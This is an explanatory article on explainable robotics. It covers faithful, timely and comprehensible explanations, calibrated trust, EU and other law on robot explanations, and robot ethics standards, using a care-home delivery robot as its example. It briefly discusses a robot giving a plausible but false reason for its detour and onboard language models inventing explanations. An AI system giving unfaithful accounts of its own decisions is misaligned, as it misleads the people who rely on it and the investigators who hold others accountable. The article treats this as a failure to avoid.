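# Explaining robot decisions to human partners: what trust, law and ethical standards require

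## What a robot explanation is and why people expect one

In robotics, an explanation is information for a person about why a robot acted, is acting or will act in a particular way. It may be a spoken sentence, a message on a nurse's phone, or a log entry that someone reads a year later. Research on how to produce such information is called explainable robotics. It borrows much from explainable AI, where researchers usually ask why a model labelled an image or scored an applicant the way it did. But robots also move, and the people around them have to step aside or take things from their grippers. A human partner is anyone who works with a robot, receives a service from it or shares space with it, whether or not that person operates it.

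There are more such people every year. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body (LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). About 117,500 of them move goods or make deliveries. The count covers 238 suppliers, with no estimate for the rest of the industry, so the true totals are probably higher.

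Care robots are still a small part of this market. Most robots in care facilities do a single job, such as carrying samples or cleaning floors, and only a few work in clinics permanently, according to idw's *Roboter-Kollege für die Station* (2026). The same release describes a project at the Charité hospital in Berlin to build a robot that opens doors and cupboards and brings supplies to patients' rooms, because nurses there and elsewhere spend around 15% of their working time on logistics. For private homes, IFR's *Executive Summary WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025) reports only 536 sales of home-care robots in 2024. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a pilot robot of this kind in New Hampshire that prompts a man with dementia several times a day to eat, drink or exercise.

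### One late delivery, four questions

In an invented case, slightly ahead of common practice, a wheeled robot in a care home sets off with a resident's morning medicine, due at 8:05. Someone has left a linen trolley across most of the east corridor, the robot's usual route. The robot turns back, goes through the dining room and arrives four minutes late. A nurse, the resident and a technician all ask why. An accident investigator would ask too if the delay led to harm, for example if the resident got up to look for the robot and fell.

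| Who asks | What the answer is for | An answer that serves |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Deciding whether to carry the next doses herself | "A trolley is blocking the east corridor. Deliveries will run four minutes late until someone moves it." |
| Resident | Knowing that nothing is wrong with her medicine | "Your medicine is here. Something was in the way, so I came round by the dining room." |
| Technician | Telling a real obstacle from a faulty sensor or an old map | The obstacle's measured position, the time of the change of route, and the computed cost of both routes |
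| Accident investigator | Establishing what happened and who could have prevented it | A time-stamped record of what the robot sensed, what it did and on what grounds |

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *IEEE P7001* that a naive user does not need a repair engineer's understanding of a robot, but may need an explanation of things the engineer finds obvious. People's questions also depend on their experience with robots. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions about household robots from 100 people. Novices asked more often about simple facts, such as what the robot had just done, while people who knew robots better asked more about how it makes decisions and how it would cope with difficulties.

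The question "why?" is ambiguous. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, imagine a user who sends a robot for a cold drink and sees it head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. A user who asks why may mean "how come?", which the robot could answer with "Your younger brother drank it this morning", or "what for?", which it could answer with "so that you can have a cold drink when you go out later".

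The nurse is also implicitly asking why the robot took the long way instead of the corridor. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of how people explain things to each other, people normally ask why one thing happened instead of another, and they hardly ever expect the complete cause. The complete cause of the detour would include the trolley, the porter who left it there, the width of the corridor and the safety margin an engineer entered in a settings file, but the nurse only wants to know about the trolley.

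### Transparency, mental models and calibrated trust

Explaining a system to non-experts is one part of transparency, which means giving someone honest, relevant information about the system's behaviour in a form they can use. This definition follows the one Winfield and colleagues wrote for the draft of IEEE 7001, an engineering standard on transparency. It covers both a user manual and a sensor log that only an investigator can read.

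A mental model is a person's picture of how a robot works, which she uses to predict what it will do. In the nurse's mental model, the robot takes the shortest route. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) treats explanation as correcting the listener's mental model with the least information she needs to make sense of the robot's plan. Here one fact is enough, because the nurse was right about how the robot chooses routes and only did not know about the trolley.

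People also make more basic errors about what a robot can perceive and understand. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) notes that people attribute more mental capacities to a robot the more human it looks. A resident who likes the robot's friendly voice may assume that it would notice if she fell. An explanation of this morning's detour won't correct that assumption, so if the robot wouldn't notice, she needs to be told separately, well before she falls.

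Trust is calibrated when a person relies on the robot as much as its actual reliability in the situation warrants. This definition separates trust, the person's attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the machine. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) calls the mismatches undertrust and overtrust. A nurse undertrusts the robot if one late delivery leads her to carry every dose herself for a month. She overtrusts it if she knows about the trolley and still sends an urgent dose. A good explanation may therefore *lower* trust. The explanation about the trolley should lead the nurse to rely on the robot less for the next half hour, but next week she should rely on it as much as she did before. In experiments, explanations do not reliably have this effect, and Winfield and colleagues list over-confidence as a possible side effect of explanations.

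### Faithful, timely and comprehensible

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation states what produced the action. "A trolley blocked the east corridor" is faithful if the blocked corridor changed the robot's route. Suppose the robot had instead answered, "I went round so as not to disturb people at breakfast." That sounds considerate but is unfaithful, because breakfast played no part in the calculation. The nurse would accept it, leave the trolley there, and get the next dose late as well.

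The breakfast answer is plausible, meaning that it sounds right to the listener, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating plausibility from faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing account of the model's reasoning. If that account is false, this may be the worst case of all. They add that listeners cannot tell from an explanation whether it is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because every explanation loses something by simplifying.

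An explanation is timely if it arrives while the person can still use it. If the message about the trolley reaches the nurse's phone as the robot turns back, she has time to walk over with the dose or send someone to clear the corridor. The same message in an evening summary would be equally accurate, but it would arrive twelve hours too late for her to do either.

An explanation is comprehensible if the intended listener can understand it and act on it. The resident can follow "Something was in the way, so I came round by the dining room", whereas "Global replan after costmap update, east segment impassable" would be useful to the technician but not to her.

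It is often impossible to have all three in full. Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, built a four-legged robot guide dog that comments on its own path in at most eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right". A fuller account would reach the person holding the harness after the chair had gone by. Twelve people, ten of them sighted and wearing eye masks, tried three versions. The version rated best overall mentioned both obstacles and the planned path and generated a comment every three seconds. It was rated above a version that left out the path and one that used more camera frames and commented every two seconds. Because there were so few participants, and the last version changed both the number of frames and the pace, this is weak evidence about the right pace. The questionnaires also measured satisfaction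 and trust, but people can be satisfied with a comment and trust it even if it doesn't accurately reflect what the planner did.

Researchers disagree about how much truth an explanation can give up to be easier to understand. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, hold that an ordinary user of a service robot does not need the real decision process. They suggest that an explanation she will understand or accept may be better than the true one, as long as it fits the behaviour she is likely to see. They demand the true reason for accident investigation and legal compliance. Winfield and colleagues' definition, by contrast, requires honesty towards every audience.

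The care home example gives some reason to agree with Winfield and colleagues. The nurse and the investigator are asking about the same four minutes, and what the robot told the nurse may well end up in her incident report. She also acts on what she hears, as the breakfast answer showed. Shortening the explanation is the safer concession, because "Something was in the way" is still true even though it leaves out nearly everything.

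### How a robot arrives at an action

Whether a true answer is available depends on how the robot decides. Its decision-making commonly divides into sensing, planning and control. Sensing turns camera images and distance readings into an estimate of what is where. Planning picks a route or a sequence of actions. Control turns the plan into motor commands many times a second and corrects for slips and bumps.

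The guide dog's vision software lists each object's type, distance and place in the picture, and its planner lists the waypoints on its intended path, each with two coordinates and a heading. A language model receives both lists as text and writes the comment. Neither list links the chair to the turn, so the language model has to infer the connection. The comment is therefore a post-hoc explanation, meaning that it is written after the decision by a process that did not make the decision, although that process works from good information about what the robot detected and planned.

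Engineers write out many robots' decisions by hand, as a fixed plan or as a behaviour tree, a branching list of conditions and actions that the robot runs through repeatedly. The care-home robot's tree might have it drive if the way is clear, wait twenty seconds if it is not, request another route if the way is still blocked, and call a nurse if there is no other route. The reason for the detour is the condition that failed and the branch the robot then took, and a technician can read both. A conventional route planner provides a nearly as good explanation, a comparison in which the route through the dining room scored better than the one through the corridor. However, the robot has to save this information, and many do not. The test of whether the way is clear also often depends on a neural network that recognises objects, so the log may show that the robot registered an obstacle but not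 what in the image led to that result.

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that the robot has learned from examples or from trial and reward, usually in the form of a neural network. With such a policy, the readable reason for an action is mostly lost. Sakai and Nagai observe that an agent trained on rewards can only explain that its action should maximise the total reward, which is equally true of everything it does. An engineer can print out every number inside the network, but Sheh and Monteath rightly say that this is neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful. Some learned models are still readable. They point out that decision trees, which computers also learn from data, can be read branch by branch.

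Vision-language-action models, which depart furthest from hand-written plans, are neural networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Given "bring this to room 12", such a model may produce motion with no separate route for anyone to inspect. Robots with language models on board can also answer "why?" in excellent English, but Wachowiak and colleagues warn that without logs of what the robot did, a language model may make the answer up. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same point about language models in general, that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that shaped the output. How well a robot speaks is therefore a poor guide to whether its answer is true.

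### Why people expect an answer

The most practical reason people expect explanations is that those who live or work beside a moving machine have to predict what it will do next and decide which tasks to leave to it. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires certain machines to communicate their planned actions to operators. Sakai and Nagai describe planning research that aims to make robots always do what people expect, so that they would arguably need no explanations. This works as long as the expected action is also a good one, but robots have different bodies and abilities from people, and often different information. For example, a robot that learns from another robot about a trolley in its path will change course before a nurse can see why.

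People also expect explanations because someone must be answerable for harm. The robot cannot pay damages or lose a licence, so responsibility falls on the care home or the manufacturer, depending on the cause. If the trolley was really there, it matters who left it. If the scanner detected a trolley in an empty corridor, the fault probably lies with the manufacturer or whoever maintains the machine. Winfield and colleagues argue that accountability is impossible without transparency.

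Finally, people affected by a decision are owed reasons for it, even when nothing has gone wrong and they can do nothing with the answer. Four minutes is a small matter, but the claim to an explanation is stronger when the robot's settings always put one wing last on the round, or when a security robot turns a visitor away. Robohub's *Robots in society, business and culture* (2026) reports a study by Xin Ye and Lionel Robert, who found that an adequate explanation from a security robot can help reduce conflict with people. That finding is evidence about what makes people accept a robot, and the moral claim does not depend on it.

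Much of this applies to software too. Someone whose loan application is rejected also wants reasons, but she has time to reread the letter, take advice and appeal. A resident with a walking frame has perhaps two seconds to work out which way a robot is about to turn, and she can't undo a collision. ABC News makes a similar point about humanoid robots, which could injure people with limited mobility by tripping and falling on them. The time available for explanations depends on the setting. Sakai and Nagai note that a team in a disaster may have none, while a household usually has plenty.

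Robots also affect people who never agreed to take part. A visitor to the care home did not buy the robot, has had no training and will not read the manual. Winfield and colleagues treat the public and bystanders as a group with needs of its own, and their minimum requirement is that nobody should mistake the robot for anything other than a machine. When the visitor meets the robot at a corner, she has to move before she can ask it anything, so she must be able to learn what she needs to know from its lights, its sounds and the way it slows down.

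## Working out which laws require the robot to explain itself

In the European Union, three laws can require someone to explain a robot's behaviour. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), sets safety requirements for the design of machines. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts duties on those who make and use AI systems, mostly for systems it classes as high-risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over what organisations do with their personal data.

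Whether each law applies depends on a different fact about the robot, so a maker or buyer can find their duties by answering the questions below. For many robots, the answer to more than one question will be yes.

| Question | Duty if the answer is yes | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Is it machinery whose behaviour evolves through learning? | The maker designs it to tell operators, where relevant, what it is going to do and why | 20 January 2027 |
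| Is it a medical device with high-risk AI? | The maker makes its output interpretable and lets people oversee it (AI Act, Articles 13 and 14) | 2 August 2028 |
| Is it a type-approved road vehicle or an aircraft? | Vehicle or aviation law replaces the Machinery Regulation | Already |
| Does it run AI for a use listed in Annex III to the AI Act, such as recognising faces at a distance? | Articles 13 and 14, and an explanation on request for people whom a decision harms (Article 86) | 2 December 2027; Article 86 on paper since 2 August 2026 |
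| Does it decide about a person, without human involvement, using personal data? | The organisation in charge explains the logic on request (GDPR) | 25 May 2018 |
| Does it converse with people? | The maker ensures that they know it is an AI system (AI Act, Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |

### Machinery, medical device or vehicle

The Machinery Regulation covers any assembly of linked parts that has a drive system and at least one moving part and is joined for a specific application, whether or not it is called a robot. In *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, Mahler (2024) compares this definition with the international standard definition of a robot and concludes that robots will regularly count as machinery unless an exclusion applies.

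The machinery rules have many exclusions. Cars, lorries and tractors that need EU type approval, the official clearance of a vehicle model before sale, fall under vehicle law, and drones fall largely under aviation law. The rules also exclude machines designed specially for the military or the police. According to recital 17 of the European Union's original text, they do cover a delivery robot that drives along the pavement without type approval, except for the risks of traffic on public roads.

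This law also excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU law on electrical or radio equipment covers them. A robot vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi is clearly excluded, but it is much less clear whether a humanoid that cooks and fetches things is a household appliance. If it is, its maker has no duty under this law to have it explain anything, even though the people living with it will have the least training. The same robot designed for care homes would be hard to classify as an appliance for domestic use.

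A robot is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating illness. This includes surgical robots but generally not carts that carry pills. Machinery law can also apply to medical devices. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, cites Article 1(12) of the Medical Devices Regulation, which requires a device that is also machinery to meet the machinery requirements wherever a relevant hazard exists and those requirements are more specific than the medical ones. The article still refers to the 2006 Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation replaces. Medical device law has no direct counterpart to the machinery-law duty to announce planned actions and the reasons for them, so that duty arguably applies to surgical robots as well.

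### "What it is going to do and why"

These words come from Annex III to the Machinery Regulation, section 1.1.6(g), the last item in a list of ergonomic principles. Under this provision, makers of certain machines should adapt them, where relevant, so that the machines respond to people adequately and appropriately, for example through words or gestures, and tell operators in a comprehensible way what they are going to do and why. The Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that follows European rules on occupational risks. The old Directive, which contains nothing similar, continues to govern machines that makers place on the market before that date.

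The provision is the nearest thing in European law to a general duty for robots to explain themselves, but it covers only machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. The Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. Mahler infers that it includes machine learning, but that does not settle whether it includes a robot whose maker trained its neural network in the factory and then froze it. Other passages suggest that the behaviour has to change in use. Annex III requires makers to assess hazards from the way the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve over its life, and it mentions a "learning phase".

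This stricter reading exempts a frozen vision-language-action model from the duty, but the wider reading doesn't. Both exempt a robot that runs entirely on a hand-written behaviour tree, although its reasons would be the easiest to report. A maker of robots that run on learned models would be unwise to rely on the stricter reading before a court or a standard settles the matter.

Only **operators** are entitled to be told the machine's plans and reasons. Annex III defines them as those who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. This includes a cleaner who wipes the robot down and a porter who pushes it out of a doorway, but not a visitor who meets it in a corridor or a patient who merely receives something from it. Mahler notes that the duty to respond to "people" has no such limit, and suggests that designers may need further roles, such as patient or family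 member. He also sees a paradox in giving operators this position in a law about machines that largely operate themselves. The AI Act uses "operator" differently, to refer to businesses and other bodies such as providers, importers and organisations that use AI.

Two other provisions of Annex III give bystanders some protection, though neither mentions reasons for what the robot does. The first requires a machine to give a warning signal and leave people time to get out of the danger zone if nobody at the controls can see whether the zone is clear and no system prevents the machine from starting with someone inside. The second, section 1.3.7, requires makers to adapt their protection against contact, and against psychological stress from the interaction, to spaces that people and machines share. A maker might meet that requirement with lights that show which way the robot will turn.

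The duty concerns *planned* actions. A robot that announces a detour as it turns back does what the provision describes, and it doesn't breach the duty if someone asks an hour later why it was late and it can't answer. The duty therefore doesn't cover questions about what has already happened, which are the most natural use of "why".

The provision requires the robot's message to be comprehensible but does not mention faithfulness. A regulator could argue that a robot which gives a false reason has not communicated why it is acting, and that seems the better reading. But the provision sets no test for faithfulness, and a maker could collect evidence that operators understand the robot's messages without ever checking the messages against the planner.

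Two general principles in Part B of the same annex loosen the duty further. Under one of them, point 2, a requirement applies only when the corresponding hazard exists for the machine, either in the conditions the maker foresees or in foreseeable abnormal situations. Section 1.1.6 covers the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress, so a maker may conclude from the risk assessment that unexplained movements cause none of these, and leave explanations out. That would be hard to defend for a robot that works at arm's length from people, but easier for one that crosses an empty warehouse at night.

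Under point 3, the requirements are mandatory, but a machine that cannot meet their objectives with the current state of the art must come as close to them as possible. A maker whose robot runs on one large neural network could argue that nobody can yet extract the true reason for a movement. Even if that is right, the maker would still have to provide some explanation, because the robot could announce where it is heading and what obstacle it has detected.

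Manufacturers therefore interpret the duty first, and authorities check afterwards. The Regulation leaves technical solutions open, and a manufacturer that follows an approved European standard is presumed to have met the requirements. According to EUROGIP, no such standards on AI exist yet under the Regulation. For now, a manufacturer has to write down its own reasoning: which operators the robot has, what they need to know in advance, and how the manufacturer found out that they understand it. A buyer can ask to see that document. A nurse cannot use the provision to demand an answer from a robot or its owner, because it regulates product design and gives her no personal right.

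### What changed for machinery in 2026

Until July 2026, robot makers expected the AI Act to add to these duties. Annex I to the Act lists EU product laws in two sections. For products under Section A, the Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly, alongside the product law. For products under Section B, which include cars and aircraft, most of the Act does not apply to high-risk AI, and the product laws have to incorporate its requirements instead.

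The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It came into force on 27 July 2026. It also requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are legal amendments the Commission adopts itself under powers from Parliament and the Council. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

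The EU's official consolidated version of the Machinery Regulation is out of date. It dates from 29 May 2026, so it lacks the new paragraphs. The change did not affect section 1.1.6(g).

The argument for the change is that manufacturers should not have to satisfy two laws for one machine. EUROGIP gives the example of a vision system that detects people, which would have come under both. With the change, a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate conformity assessments (formal checks against the legal requirements) for the AI component and the whole machine. Some of the overlap was real, because both laws required human oversight and records, as Mahler had found two years earlier. The records differed in their required contents and retention periods.

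But the AI Act already had ways to deal with this. In recital 37 of the Omnibus itself, EU legislators describe the Act as complementing product law without duplicating it, and list three provisions that let companies combine the Act's procedures with their existing ones. Ståhl and Romani (2026) make the same point for the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes by hand, but afterwards there is no explanation of the failure and no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They fear that protections against such cases will be on hold until 2028 and then return in a weaker form. Manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but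 Ståhl and Romani object that a standard cannot create protections that the law lacks.

Their complaint about limbo is the weaker of the two. The AI Act's high-risk duties for machinery had never taken effect, and the Omnibus postponed the same duties to 2 August 2028 for products that stayed in Section A, such as medical devices. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will have its version of these duties no later than medical devices do. If the Commission is late, there will be a real gap. That could easily happen, since the EU cited delays in preparing standards as one reason for postponing the AI Act's duties.

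The worry about content is better founded. The delegated acts must reflect the "relevant requirements" of Chapter III, Section 2, of the AI Act, which includes the articles on transparency and human oversight, and of four other articles. That wording gives the Commission some discretion over which requirements to include. The list also omits Article 26, which sets duties for organisations that use high-risk AI, including a duty on employers to inform workers before using it in the workplace. The Machinery Regulation mainly binds manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so this duty may not apply to AI in machines.

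The Omnibus also changed the definition of safety components, the parts whose AI can be high-risk. The definition now excludes AI that only assists users or adds convenience and has no bearing on safety, but it still covers AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. Explanation software that seems only to assist users may still be covered, because if people step aside when a robot announces a left turn, a wrong announcement can injure someone. A maker who wants people to act on such announcements should therefore assess the software as a possible safety component.

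### What the AI Act still requires

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows two ways a robot's AI can be high-risk. Under Article 6(1), it is high-risk if it is a product in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an assessment by an independent body. Under Article 6(2), it is high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, emotion recognition or allocating work based on people's behaviour or traits.

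Articles 13 and 14 apply to high-risk systems on both routes, except where the product is in Section B. Medical devices remain in Section A, as the law firm Reed Smith points out, along with toys and lifts. The AI in a surgical robot will therefore usually have to meet both articles from 2 August 2028. The Annex III route doesn't depend on the machine. Mahler's example is software for migration control, which the Act treats the same way on a robot as on a laptop. A patrol robot that recognises faces comes under Articles 13 and 14 from 2 December 2027, even though the robot is machinery.

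Article 13 is about information for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. The maker must design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply correct and comprehensible instructions. The requirement to be correct goes further than anything in section 1.1.6(g), but it applies to the manual, not to what the robot tells people as it works. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities for providing information that helps to explain its output. A maker must therefore document any explanation function it has built, but may still comply without one if the hospital can interpret the output by other means.

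Article 14 requires the maker to enable the people who oversee the system to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The maker must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article thus treats overtrust as something for overseers to keep in mind, and does not require makers to show that explanations reduce it.

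The high-risk rules exempt some older designs. If a maker lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before the rules start to apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital that buys a surgical robot in 2029 may therefore get one to which neither article applies, so it should ask when the first unit of that model went on sale.

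Article 50 covers far more robots. It has applied since 2 August 2026 to products that talk to users, whether or not they are high-risk, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses. The maker must ensure that people learn, no later than their first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. It is mostly obvious with a wheeled cabinet that speaks, but less so if the same system telephones a resident's daughter. Under the Act's recitals, makers should also allow for age and disability when they design for people in such groups, so what is obvious to a nurse may not be obvious enough for a man with dementia. Article 50 also requires a machine-readable mark in synthetic speech, and an organisation that uses emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it. None of these duties requires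 anyone to give a reason for what the robot does.

Because machinery was moved to Section B, nearly all of the AI Act, including Article 50, no longer applies to AI that is high-risk because of its safety role in a machine. A separate speech program on the same robot is not high-risk in this way, so Article 50 still covers it. On a literal reading, Article 50 might not cover a single neural network that both talks and keeps the robot from hitting people. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this, and telling people that the robot is an AI system takes almost no effort.

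Article 86 comes closest to a personal right to an explanation. Under its wording, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, someone subject to a decision based on the output of an Annex III system can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must believe that it adversely affects her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover AI in critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively, which a general description of how such systems work would not do.

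artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, which the Omnibus did not change. But the Omnibus postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that determine which Annex III systems are high-risk. Until then, a deployer can argue that the right to an explanation does not apply because no system yet counts as high-risk. It is safer for deployers to prepare their explanations now.

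### When a person can ask for reasons under the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers robots that process personal data just as it covers other computers. Article 22 restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on her. Such decisions are allowed only with safeguards, and only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under Article 15(1)(h), she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller, the organisation that determines why and how the data are processed, must answer. For a robot, that is usually the hospital, shop or care home that uses it. The Commission proposed a new wording of Article 22 in November 2025, so the version in force may differ from the one described here.

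The EU Court of Justice explained what such information must contain in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A formula or an algorithm is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have led to a different result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against those of the person asking.

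This ruling requires more than the Machinery Regulation does. The explanation must describe what was actually applied, so a plausible story made up afterwards would not comply. If a robot's onboard language model generates an explanation without access to the real decision, the controller could be in breach.

Still, a robot's movements seldom trigger these rights. When a robot swerves round a person, its camera images may well be personal data, but it isn't deciding anything about her rights or prospects, and it would swerve round a chair in much the same way. The swerve usually delays her by a second. A collision can affect someone very seriously, but it doesn't normally result from a decision based on facts about the person injured.

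Refusing someone entry is different, because a security robot that compares a visitor's face with a list of banned people and keeps the door shut has made an automated decision about an identified person, using her data. Whether the effect is significant enough depends on what she is kept from. Being turned away from a shop may not qualify, whereas being kept from work or from a dying parent very likely would. Article 22 does not apply if a guard can really review the case, but it may still apply if the guard always follows the robot. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court treated the calculation of a credit score as itself an automated decision where a lender draws strongly on the score. Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of the remaining cases, since it does not require the decision to be fully automated. Face recognition of this kind also needs its own legal basis under the GDPR, which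 an explanation does not provide.

### Outside the European Union

None of the four countries compared here has an equivalent of section 1.1.6(g) in its national machinery law. Their rules instead resemble the GDPR or Article 50, giving rights to people subject to automated decisions or requiring notice that AI is being used.

The **United States** has no federal statute that requires robots in general to explain their actions, but some state laws cover particular cases. California's privacy regulations, for example, apply to automated technology that replaces human judgement in significant decisions about consumers, such as those on health care, housing and employment. Businesses that use this technology must comply by 1 January 2027, and must then provide information about the logic and the outcome on request. The regulations do not cover a robot's choice of route, and they do not cover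 entry to a building in itself.

Great Britain still regulates machinery under 2008 rules that implemented the old Machinery Directive, while Northern Ireland follows EU machinery law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK version of Article 22. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions more freely, unless they use especially sensitive data such as health records. They must still inform the person affected and let them contest the decision before a human. UK courts may take account of the ruling in C-203/22 but do not have to follow it.

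South Korea comes closest to a general duty. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses that provide high-impact AI, in fields such as health care and transport, to have a plan for explaining the system's results and the main criteria behind them as far as is technically feasible. They must also tell users in advance that a product uses such AI. The Act could apply to some medical and transport robots, but it does not require a robot to announce its next move. Korean data protection law also lets people ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions.

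Since 2021, **China**'s Personal Information Protection Law has given people the right to an explanation when an automated decision has a major influence on their rights and interests, and the right to refuse a decision made by automated means alone. Rules in force since September 2025 require labels on AI-generated content, including synthetic speech. For a maker who sells in all these markets, EU law therefore determines what the robot must tell people about its movements.

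### Applying the questions to the care-home robot

The robot that brings the morning medicine is machinery, not a vehicle in the legal sense. It is also not a medical device as long as it only transports what a nurse has packed, but it would become one if the maker added a function for monitoring residents' health. The care home should find out when the maker placed the robot on the market. If that was before 20 January 2027, the old Directive applies and there is no duty to explain a detour.

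Section 1.1.6(g) probably applies to a later robot if it learns from experience which corridors are busy at breakfast, but probably not if it follows a fixed behaviour tree and a conventional route planner. If the provision applies, the maker must consider what operators need to be told in advance. The nurse who sends the robot on its round is an operator, so the message "A trolley is blocking the east corridor, I am going through the dining room", sent as the robot turns back, is the kind of communication the provision calls for. The resident waiting for her medicine is not an operator, unless pressing the button that opens the drawer counts as operating the machine. The robot must respond to her adequately and appropriately, but it need not give a reason.

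If the software that detects people and stops the robot is a learning system with a safety function, it requires an independent assessment. The delegated acts due by August 2028 will add requirements. Until the Commission publishes them, a home that signs a long contract could ask the maker to commit to updates.

The detour gives nobody a right under the GDPR, because a trolley caused it and no resident's data was involved. If the home turned on a function that checks each resident's face before the drawer opens, and the robot then refused to release a heart medicine, that would be an automated decision about a person, with possibly serious consequences. Unless a nurse reviewed the decision in time, the home would very likely have to explain on request how the robot reached it. Article 86 of the AI Act would probably not help the resident, since Annex III exempts systems that only confirm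 a person's claimed identity.

Article 50 already applies to robots that use AI to talk to people. It would be enough to tell new residents in one sentence, when they first meet the robot, that they are talking to an AI, and to repeat this for those who forget.

Of the four people who asked about the late delivery, the law entitles at most the nurse to an explanation, and only if the message reaches her before or during the detour. The technician is also an operator, but he asks after the event. The investigator has to rely on separate record-keeping duties. If the home wants the robot to answer the resident truthfully, or to answer anyone after the event, it will have to write that into the purchase contract.

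## Setting the level of transparency from ethical standards

A contract that only requires a robot to be "transparent" gives the buyer nothing to check on delivery. Two standards help make that requirement testable. IEEE 7001-2021, from an international engineering association, sets out levels of transparency for different groups of people. BS 8611, a British guide to robot ethics, helps makers and buyers work out what harm a robot could do, and therefore which levels they need. Neither standard is law, and both rest on moral claims that have serious critics.

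### What makers owe to the people around a robot

People can understand reasons, and respecting them includes giving them some. A maker whose robot steers round people without telling them anything treats them as objects. People may also want to contest a decision that matters to them, and to do so they need to know what it was based on. Winfield and colleagues point out that, under the OECD's AI guidelines, transparency should help people both understand and challenge outcomes. For example, if a robot keeps a resident's medicine drawer shut because it failed to match her face, she can call a nurse to overrule it once she knows the reason.

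Vulnerable people also need protection from deception. Researchers, lawyers, artists and people from industry addressed this in the Principles of Robotics, which they drafted in 2010 at a retreat of two UK research councils, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). Under the fourth of the five principles, reprinted in *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017), designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent. The drafters were concerned that when someone grows attached to a companion robot, the manufacturer could claim that the robot has needs and charge the family for meeting them. They accept that a robot may give the impression of intelligence, as long as anyone who owns it or deals with it can find out what it really is. They considered bar codes and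 a public register for this purpose, and found the fourth principle the hardest to word. Bryson, one of the drafters, recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) striking agreement among the academics that robots' charisma, and people's eagerness to identify with machines, posed the greatest moral hazards.

*Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception* is sceptical about applying principle four, and traces some difficulties with the principles to another aim of care robots, letting people live by their own choices. A resident who knows that the robot is a machine may still enjoy chatting to it as if it were not, and constant reminders would spoil that for her. The principle also concerns only what the robot is, so a robot could disclose that it is a machine and still give false reasons for being late.

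### Reliability and the double standard

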